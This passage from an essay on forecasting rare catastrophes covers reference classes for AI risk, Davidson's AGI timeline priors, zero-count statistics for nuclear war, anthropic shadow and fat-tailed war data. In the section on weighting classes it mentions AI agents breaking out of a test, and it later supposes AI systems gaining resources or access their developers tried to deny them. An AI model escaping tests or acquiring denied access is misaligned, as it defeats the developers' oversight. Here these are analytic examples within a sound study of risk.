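| Weapons of mass destruction | Three (chemical, biological and nuclear) | States will race to build it, then try to limit it |
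| Encounters between groups or species of unequal power | Hundreds, many of them linked | The weaker side will often lose its land, its freedom or its life |
| Changes in the world economy's growth rate | Three or four | Growth will become perhaps a hundred times faster |

The default view relies on the first class, which is large but open to two objections. Elmore's is that technologies have too little in common. A simpler one is that the base rate depends on how finely someone divides technology up. Nuclear weapons are one case in a hundred if a historian lists only major inventions, and one in a hundred thousand if she counts every patented kitchen gadget. Both lists cover the same history, but the second makes technology look a thousand times safer.

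General-purpose technologies are a better match for AI's role in the economy. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list about two dozen, starting with the domestication of plants and animals. These cases are useful for questions about factories, wages and productivity, but whether they appear beneficial depends on the period examined, since many early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. They are less useful for questions about control because technologies such as steam engines did not choose their own actions.

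Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons form a very small class of cases, and their record is mixed. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the two atomic bombs of 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. Most countries have since joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that governments can restrain a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

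Like nerve gas, AI provokes rivalry between states. But governments could give up nerve gas without taking anything away from their citizens, whereas millions of people and companies already pay for AI, so a treaty to limit it would have far more opponents. On the other hand, most AI developers want to sell something useful, while the makers of nerve gas wanted it to kill people.

Encounters between groups of unequal power give the worst outlook. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to small Spanish forces and their local allies within about fifteen years of each other. In 1835 Māori from New Zealand's North Island, some armed with muskets, invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori living there. Other species have fared as badly, including the moa, large flightless birds that died out within about two centuries of people arriving in New Zealand. Exceptions include Siam, which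 stayed independent while European empires took over its neighbours, and Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army in 1896.

There are hundreds of cases of a stronger society encountering a weaker one, but a large share of them belong to the same few centuries of European expansion, so they are far from independent. Disease, which AI systems don't carry, caused most of the deaths in the Americas. The biggest difference is that the stronger side arrived with its own purposes, whereas people build AI systems and try to choose their purposes. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how much one doubts that developers can do this reliably, which was already in dispute.

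### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the last class in the table in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divides two million years of economic history into three periods, or modes, in each of which output doubled at a regular interval. He adds an earlier period in which the brains of the largest-brained animals grew. The table uses the doubling times from Hanson's draft of May 2000, and the speed-up is each doubling time divided by the next.

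| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economies | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming economies | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industrial economies | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The last doubling time is shorter than the actual one of about 15 years because, in the model, the change from farming to industry was still under way in 2000. If the next speed-up is about as large as one of the earlier three, the world economy will eventually double every one to two and a half weeks.

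Hanson's forecast of the next change in growth depends on how he joins the past periods together. His preferred model lets farming and industry help each other grow, and it fits the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent. A simpler model that adds up four separate kinds of growth has an error of 1.8 per cent, so the data hardly favour one over the other. Yet the simpler model allows a next doubling time from less than three weeks to four years. For the date of the change, the preferred model gave 1976 or 1996, both already past, and the simpler one gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

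The data are also thin. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, and the early ones are population estimates converted to output by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, raises the more basic doubt that the same history could show growth speeding up continuously, with no separate modes. In that case, there are no past transitions to include in the class.

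Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, which is about as much as three or four cases can support. The pattern also doesn't show whether people would be better off, since an economy that doubled every fortnight could make everyone rich or make them redundant.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system might improve itself rapidly and far surpass all others. Hanson expected any acceleration to spread through the whole economy, as it had with farming and industry. He thought past transitions would give better forecasts than reasoning about the internal workings of a machine nobody had built, and he predicted that people would find excuses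 for treating the next transition as an exception.

A blogger called taw put AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that such beliefs had never once come true. Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) replied that anyone can play this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky said that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, after which very little went on as before. The three classes lead to three different forecasts, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that one of them was obviously the right choice.

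Yudkowsky's main argument concerned the evidence for the outside view. In one experiment, students in Japan expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before. The past is an excellent guide here because each essay is much like the earlier ones. He saw no reason to think that a method that works for homework would also work for a class of three or four cases that differ from each other as much as they differ from the case in question.

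Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation and had offered many arguments besides the growth figures. He sees the difference between outside and inside views as one of degree. Outside views use simple features whose value people already know, while inside views use longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well others had done when reasoning with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

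Hanson and Yudkowsky then found the same problem in a question about aliens. Hanson thought past contact between human peoples was the obvious guide to meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why people shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend in those contacts, which had become more peaceful as technology improved, and conclude that very advanced aliens would be very peaceful. He suspected that people often make a "selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion".

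Yudkowsky is right that successful forecasts about essays and railways give little support to a forecast based on three or four transitions. But his preferred alternative, weak predictions based on causes, had no record of success in this field either. Hanson's request for such a record was fair, and it applies to his own method as well as Yudkowsky's.

Eleven years later, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the term. He listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He had even heard some people call one well-known model of AI progress an outside view and others call it an inside view.

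Kokotajlo worries that these other methods benefit from a reputation that reference classes earned. A forecaster who says disaster is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only find the idea weird, and listeners can't tell which. He suggests saying "analogy" when the cases are few or the resemblance is loose. By that standard, most of the classes proposed for AI are analogies. His example is an imaginary speaker torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species.

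### Forecasting with weak precedents

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) shows how forecasters can use precedents this loose if they are open about it. Davidson set out to estimate how likely researchers were to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He began by ignoring all evidence about how close researchers were to developing it.

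Laplace's rule gives a first answer. Researchers had been trying since 1956 without success, so after 64 failed years the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 at about 20 per cent. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the very first year. He replaces that 50 per cent with a lower starting probability taken from reference classes. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *X*, the chance in the year after 64 failures is 1 in (*X* + 64), and the chance over the sixteen years to 2036 works out as

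16 / (*X* + 79).

With *X* = 2, this is Laplace's 20 per cent. With *X* = 300, it is about 4 per cent.

Davidson considers four classes to find a reasonable *X*. He relies most on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, but the history of such fields is so varied that he thinks anything from 50 to 3,000 is defensible. Developments that transformed work and society suggest an *X* above 130, though he counts only two such developments. Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 suggest an *X* above 100, because a lower value would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 170. They have the best data, but he considers them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

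This is Reichenbach's difficulty again, since the classes with good statistics do not resemble the case. Davidson also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years, which raises the estimate because both were growing quickly. His overall figure was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18, and he says he set many of the inputs by intuition.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was. Davidson's answer is that he doesn't need literal trials, only a reasonable spread of guesses about how much effort AGI will take. That seems right, but it means the forecast depends less on the historical classes than the arithmetic suggests.

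Davidson meant the 8 per cent as a starting point, and newer evidence has moved most forecasters far from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. These forecasts use different definitions from Davidson's, but forecasters clearly gave little weight to a base rate built from four loose classes once they could watch AI systems improve. The base rate also concerned only when AGI would arrive, not what it would do.

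### What the weights decide

Someone who can't choose one class can use several and weight them. Take a forecaster who is 90 per cent confident that AI belongs with ordinary technologies and gives a 10 per cent chance that it belongs with unequal encounters. She puts the rate of disaster at 0.5 per cent for ordinary technologies and 50 per cent for unequal encounters. These figures are only for illustration. Her chance of disaster is then

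0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 0.45% + 5% = 5.45%.

About 92 per cent of the risk in her forecast comes from the comparison she thinks is probably wrong. If she spent years studying ordinary technologies and found that they caused disaster half as often as she had thought, her forecast would fall only from about 5.5 to 5.2 per cent. The long record of beneficial inventions makes up most of the case for the default view, but it has almost no effect on her forecast.

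The estimated risk depends heavily on the weights. A colleague who accepts both rates but gives unequal encounters a weight of 1 per cent arrives at a risk of about 1 per cent. Another who gives them 30 per cent arrives at about 15 per cent. All three agree about history, so arguing about cotton mills and bicycles would not bring them closer. They disagree about whether AI might come to relate to people as a stronger group relates to a weaker one.

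Evidence about AI itself can change the weights. Suppose AI agents are three times as likely to break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, if AI belongs with unequal encounters than if it does not. The breakout should then raise the weight on that class from 10 to 25 per cent, and the chance of disaster to about 13 per cent. Years in which more capable systems stayed within their limits would lower both again.

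This method is easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a class in which disaster is certain, give it an arbitrary weight of 1 per cent, and add almost a full percentage point to the estimated risk. Even a small weight needs a reason. The method also treats AI as belonging permanently to one class, when it might behave like an ordinary technology in 2026 and like a stronger party later, so forecasters have to say which year they are talking about.

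### Ways to choose

The most promising way to choose a reference class is to ask why its cases turned out as they did. If Venn's doctor learned that English visitors to Madeira fell ill from drinking too much of the wine, she could send a teetotal John Smith there without worrying about his nationality. For AI, the right class depends on the question being asked. General-purpose technologies are a reasonable class for forecasting how long hospitals will take to reorganise, because AI faces many of the obstacles that electric motors did, but they are a poor class for judging whether people could lose control of AI, because a motor could not choose whether to cooperate with the people running a factory. Some of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over reference classes would end if they said which question they were trying to answer.

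This approach requires a theory of why past cases turned out as they did, and the small classes have too few cases to test one. For example, deterrence, treaties, moral revulsion and luck could each explain why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, and three kinds of weapon are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Averaging over classes keeps a forecaster from relying on one comparison and shows which disagreements matter. But the forecaster still has to choose the weights, and equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the cases are divided into classes. Someone who lists radio, television, cameras, bicycles and weapons as five classes gives weapons a fifth of the total, while someone who lists only gadgets and weapons gives them half. Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who mix several methods by intuition and believe, wrongly in his reading, that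 research on successful forecasting supports this.

Forecasters can also test a reference class on cases whose outcomes are known. An observer in 1700 with Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming could have applied the two earlier speed-ups to farming's doubling time of 909 years and forecast a new growth mode that doubled every four to six years. The actual doubling time was about fifteen years. The forecast would have been off by a factor of about three, but far closer than one that assumed the farming rate would continue. However, this is only one success, and Hanson chose his modes already knowing the history.

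No such test is available for AGI, because the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. Forecasters could instead test the classes on smaller questions, as Roth and Tolbert recommend for hospitals. Someone who relies on general-purpose technologies should expect productivity to rise late and firms to change slowly. Someone who relies on unequal encounters should expect AI systems to gain resources or access that their developers tried to deny them, and to do so more often as they grow more capable. After fifty such questions, one class would probably deserve more weight than the other. The result would apply to the AI systems of those years, and a forecaster would still have to judge whether much stronger systems belonged in the same class.

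## What a past without catastrophe shows about rare catastrophes

No past technology has wiped out humanity, so a forecaster will find no such case however they group past technologies. That doesn't make the risk zero, and statisticians have worked out how large the risk of an event could be when nobody has yet seen it happen.

### From a zero count to a probability

If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. The rule assumes that before the first trial, every value of the chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

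We can derive the rule by marking the unknown chance as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another random point on the line, and the event happens if that point falls to the left of the mark. After *n* trials without the event, all *n* points lie to the right. The mark and these points divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to take any place in the order, and only one gap lies to the left of the mark, so the chance of the event is 1/(*n* + 2).

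Laplace's own example was the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), he took history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for someone who understands why it rises. He also pointed out that people tossing a coin could learn nothing about the next toss from earlier ones if they changed the coin before every toss.

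Doctors often want an upper limit instead. If an operation kills a patient with probability *p*, the probability of *n* operations without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read about an operation with no complications. After 50 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

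The upper limit can be far above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray dye that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. But a doctor who expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one would, on one reasonable set of assumptions, estimate the next patient's risk at about 0.02 per cent. Her estimate depends heavily on her prior expectation because the 167 cases provide so little information.

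Treating the upper limit as the cautious choice can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill came out at about 5 per cent with a best estimate of the false-alarm rate, but below 2 per cent with the upper limit.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

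Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of use in the next year at 1 in 83, or 1.2 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit on that chance is about 3.6 per cent.

| Annual chance of use | Probability of 81 years without use | Probability of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
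| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

The 81 years without a catastrophe make an annual risk of 10 per cent very hard to believe. But they would not be very surprising if the annual risk were 0.1 or 1 per cent, and a child born today would be much more likely to face a catastrophe in their lifetime at the higher of those two rates.

Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule applies here too, because the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50 per cent. Winkler and his co-authors point out that statisticians use several starting assumptions to represent ignorance, and that these give different estimates when an event has never been observed. Another common assumption would put the chance of nuclear war at 0.6 per cent a year instead of 1.2.

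The result also depends on when the count begins. Starting just after Nagasaki leaves out the only year anyone used nuclear weapons. If 1945 is included, the record is one year of use in 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2.4 per cent. A good reason to leave 1945 out, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, is that Japan didn't know nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That leaves 71 years and raises the upper limit to about 4.1 per cent.

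Both calculations also assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is true. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. The crisis also changed the risk in later years, because it led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. Hellman still uses a constant risk for the future, since nobody knows when the next such month will come.

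If the risk of nuclear war has varied since 1945, the years without one limit only how high the average risk could plausibly have been. One country had nuclear weapons in August 1945 and nine have them now, so that average could understate the risk over the next few decades. It could also overstate the risk if governments have learned from their mistakes. To choose between these possibilities, a forecaster has to study the causes of nuclear war.

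Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that the frequency of past nuclear wars is no guide, because there have been too few. This is a fair objection to treating 1.2 per cent as the actual risk, but it is too strong against the upper limit, which only excludes risks so high that a war would almost certainly have happened by now.

### Near misses

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war in 1962. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war that year at between one in three and even. A forecaster who counts only whether war occurred treats 1962 the same as a year without a crisis.

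The Concorde shows what such a count can miss. No Concorde had a fatal crash until July 2000, when one burst a tyre on the runway. The tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane came down. Concordes had flown so little that this one crash turned the safest airliner in the world, statistically, into the most dangerous. Yet Concorde tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the remaining two steps, the fire and the crash, from fires on other aircraft.

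Several chains of this kind partly unfolded during the Cuban missile crisis. The crews of American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to reports that emerged only in 2002, one submarine captain ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25 per cent is a reasonable guess for the chance that it would have been used. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion of Cuba, not knowing that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

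If a crisis this dangerous happens once in 81 years and has a one in three to one in two chance of ending in nuclear war, the annual risk of nuclear war from such crises is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Hellman, who also considers lesser incidents, estimates the total risk at around 1 per cent a year.

Spencer Graves describes a more general method of listing incidents, modeling the time between them and judging how likely each would be to end in war if it happened again. When someone called the last step rank speculation, Graves answered that people who refuse to speculate behave as if the risk were negligible, which is also an unrealistic speculation.

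A long list of near misses does not by itself improve an estimate of the risk of war. Suppose a historian finds 60 incidents since 1945, none of which led to war. The 3/*n* rule puts an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the average chance that an incident leads to war. At that rate, 60 incidents would produce three expected wars in 81 years, or 3.7 per cent a year, the same limit she would get by applying the rule to the years themselves. The list helps only if she has another way to judge how close each incident came to war, such as the testimony of the officers on the submarine.

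A near miss can also be reassuring if a safeguard prevented the catastrophe. The safeguard worked if the second officer stepped in because Soviet procedures required his consent, but the world was lucky if he merely happened to be on board. Forecasters also need to know whether a safeguard or a lack of ability limited the damage from the Hugging Face breach.

### Survivors looking back

Only survivors can examine the historical record, which creates a bias called observation selection. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, whereas billions of people would survive a nuclear attack on a city.

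If the annual risk of human extinction since 1945 had been 0.01 per cent, the probability of surviving these 81 years would have been 99.2 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent if the annual risk had been 1 per cent. Survival is therefore about 2.2 times as likely at the lower risk, so someone who thought the two risks equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of 69 per cent.

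One could object that people can only observe their own survival. If so, the probability of observing survival is 100 per cent under both estimates, and the 81 years give no reason to prefer either.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this objection with an example. A volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 2,000 planets like ours, about 1,000 would have an eruption, and 100 of those would still have people afterwards. The 1,000 planets without an eruption would also still have people. Only 100 of the 1,100 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past, so their record would understate the true 50 per cent chance by a factor of 5.5.

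The factor grows as the eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survived one, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common they were. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of such events.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it doesn't solve a geologist's problem, which is to infer an unknown chance of eruption from what she sees. The arithmetic starts with a known chance and works out what survivors will see.

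We can see the difference by comparing 100,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 in each million years with 100,000 where it is 1 in 11. On every planet, people again have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. The table shows roughly how many planets still have people after 11 million years.

| | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
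| Still inhabited | 139 | 39,100 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Suppose a geologist finds exactly one eruption in her planet's 11 million years. If she takes survival for granted, she should suspect that her planet is the dangerous kind, because 39 per cent of survivors on dangerous planets have that record, compared with 10 per cent on safer ones. Ćirković and his co-authors worry about this effect. But survivors are about 280 times as common on the safer planets. When she counts both facts, her evidence is about 70 times as likely on a safer planet, where the true chance is the 1 in 11 that she observed.

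Thomas supports this with a story about a Martian studying the earth, whose own survival never depended on eruptions here. She can treat the earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human geologist with the same data knows no more about eruptions than the Martian does, so Thomas thinks the two should reach the same estimate.

He also compares two ways to study a diet. A researcher who looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Everyone interviewed at the end is alive in both studies, but how much their survival shows about the diet depends on how the researcher chose them.

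Thomas has the stronger argument. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have found himself dead, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas admits that his full analysis depends on disputed choices about how people should reason when they don't know who they are, so the question remains open.

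If Thomas is right, the original calculation for the years since 1945 stands, but its ratio of 2.2 to 1 was never strong evidence. It would hardly change the mind of someone who already has good reason to think the risk is high.

### The 200,000-year record

A much longer record gives a much lower limit. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the age of our species to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the annual risk of extinction is *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is

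*e*^(−*μt*).

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses 200,000 years as a cautious age for *Homo sapiens*. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the paper treats any higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the genus *Homo*, which has existed for about two million years, gives an annual limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits are roughly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

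They also tested whether observation selection could have misled them. If a species needs a very long time to develop the science to study its past, any species that does so will find a long history, however common extinction is. In most of their models this makes little difference. If extinction were common, the few species that developed science would be those that did so unusually fast, and they would find short histories. The record becomes useless only if science is almost certain to take nearly 200,000 years, which they find implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by about 164,000 years ago, long before these became widespread elsewhere.

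Thomas thinks that even this correction is unnecessary, since a long wait before science developed would itself be evidence that extinction is rare. The limits also agree with the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years and with the fossil record, which contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years, so the rest provide no evidence about their risk. Snyder-Beattie et al. give an example. If the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was one in three, and only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

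New technology can also make old dangers worse. Air travel can carry a disease to every continent, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

A long natural record does apply to a new machine if the process the machine creates has already occurred in nature. Cosmic rays offered this kind of reassurance about the Large Hadron Collider, because they had long produced similar collisions. Ćirković and his co-authors call an earlier argument of this kind partly misleading, because it ignored observation selection. There is no comparable natural record for hydrogen bombs or for AI systems that plan and write software.

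There are still reasons to doubt that a new technology would cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, despite their ability to learn and respond. These reasons come from knowledge of people and their environments, so they would have been just as strong in 1945, before there were any years without catastrophe to count.

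### Fat tails and the decline of war

The catastrophes discussed so far either happen or don't. Wars also vary in size, so a quiet period can mislead in another way. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare extreme events account for much of the total. A single war, for example, can kill more people than all the others in its century. Height isn't fat-tailed, since even the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

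Suppose that wars ten times as deadly are about three times as rare, which is close to what researchers find for large wars between states. A typical set of 40 wars might then look like this.

| Deaths per war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 |

The largest of the 40 wars accounts for 71 per cent of the deaths. A historian who studied a period that happened to contain only the other 39 would calculate an average of about 107,000 deaths per war, compared with about 354,000 for all 40.

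In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. Annual deaths in war fell from roughly 300 per 100,000 people at the height of the Second World War to fewer than 1 in the early 2000s, and no two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker credits trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing distaste for war, among other causes.

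Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo replied with data on conflicts over the past two thousand years, focusing on those that killed more than 50,000 people. In Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they report that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling and that year-to-year changes in the average make it look smaller than it is. They also find that the time since the last great war does not help predict the next one. Cirillo writes in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically because such wars are so far apart.

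The average death toll of a war must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive, but the distribution has such a fat tail that the average appears infinite. So a sample average can stay far too low for a long time and then jump after one event.

Pinker had discussed this distribution in the book, and he answered that he had never claimed another world war was impossible. He also relies on evidence besides war deaths, such as the large fall in western European murder rates after the Middle Ages. A single huge event affects murder statistics far less than it affects war deaths. But lower murder rates don't show that a world war has become less likely, because the things that restrain individuals may not restrain governments.

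The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the claim about war in a 2018 paper. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to simulate many histories in which the underlying risk never changed. In these histories, neither the quiet of the decades after 1945 nor the violence of the thirty years before was unusual. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

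The risk may still have fallen despite this result. Clauset writes in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that efforts to prevent large wars have not yet changed the statistics enough to reveal whether they are working. A real fall in the risk and a run of luck would look much alike after so short a time. Pinker may therefore be right about the causes of peace, but the length of the peace can't show that they work. He needs other evidence, such as comparisons of how often democracies and dictatorships go to war.

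The numbers have since worsened. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its series began in 1946. About 129,000 people died in them, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide. That rate is several times that of the mid-2000s but far below that of the early 1950s, when the Korean War pushed it above 20. Clauset's data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

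If fat tails make forty good years too few to establish that war is declining, then the few bad years in these figures are also too few to establish that the decline is over.

### What a safe record rules out

A record without a catastrophe rules out a steady risk much higher than three divided by the number of trials. Lowering the limit for nuclear war to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without one. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, and after three years without a catastrophe, the same method can't exclude a steady risk of 63 per cent a year. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower come from other evidence.

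The upper limit on the risk falls as the number of trials without a catastrophe grows. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a type of accident that has never happened in a decade must be very rare. People have had billions of conversations with AI systems. A billion conversations without a catastrophe imply a risk of at most about 3 in a billion for the next one, if it involves the same kind of system and the same kinds of request.

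A developer that releases a more capable model breaks the first condition. If a forecaster counts releases instead, 30 of them without a catastrophe limit the risk to about 10 per cent for each further release, and even that assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. Laplace said that past tosses are useless if someone changes the coin every time. Successive AI models have a lot in common, so their record has some use, but it becomes less informative with each change that affects what a system can do or how well people can control it.

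## How forecasts from long trends and past cases have fared

Forecasters have extended trends and counted past cases for centuries, so we can check how well they did. Thomas Malthus based his forecast on a far longer trend than today's optimists have, and he had a good explanation for it, but he was wrong about the next two centuries.

### Malthus

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), written partly as a reply to Condorcet, Malthus argued that whenever wages rose above what a family needed to survive, couples married earlier and more of their children lived. A generation later, more workers were competing for the same jobs and food, so wages fell back. This describes most of history up to his time well. For example, English labourers' gains after the Black Death mostly disappeared as the population recovered.

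Malthus illustrated the argument with Britain, whose population he put at 7 million. If nothing held it back, it would double every 25 years, as he believed the American population had. He thought even an enthusiast could not expect farmers to add food for more than another 7 million people every 25 years. At those rates, Britain would have 112 million people after a century but food for only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and delayed marriage to slow population growth long before then, and most people to stay poor.

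Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million at the first census, in 1801, to 37 million in 1901. That was an increase of about three and a half times, well short of the fivefold growth in food that Malthus had allowed as a maximum. Britain also imported much of its food by then, and from the 1870s couples had fewer children even as they grew richer, which his theory gave no reason to expect. But for decades the evidence had seemed to support him, because the population doubled between 1801 and 1851 while real wages hardly rose before 1840.

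This is a problem for the causes view as well as for trend extrapolation. Someone who checked Malthus's causes in 1798 would have found them still operating and made the same forecast. Condorcet came closer to the truth with much weaker evidence.

Suppose someone had predicted every fifty years, starting in the year 1, that ordinary people in Britain would be about as poor fifty years later. Most of the first 36 forecasts, covering eighteen centuries, would have been roughly right, but that record would have given no warning that nearly all of the later ones would be wrong.

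### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Julian Simon, who argued that scarcity drives people to find substitutes, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Paul Ehrlich accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

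Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran Simon's bet with Ehrlich for every possible starting year from 1900, using American price data up to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, and 59 per cent of the 83 bets lasting 25 years. Simon's admirers often cite the bet as proof that resources aren't running out, but the actual decade was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

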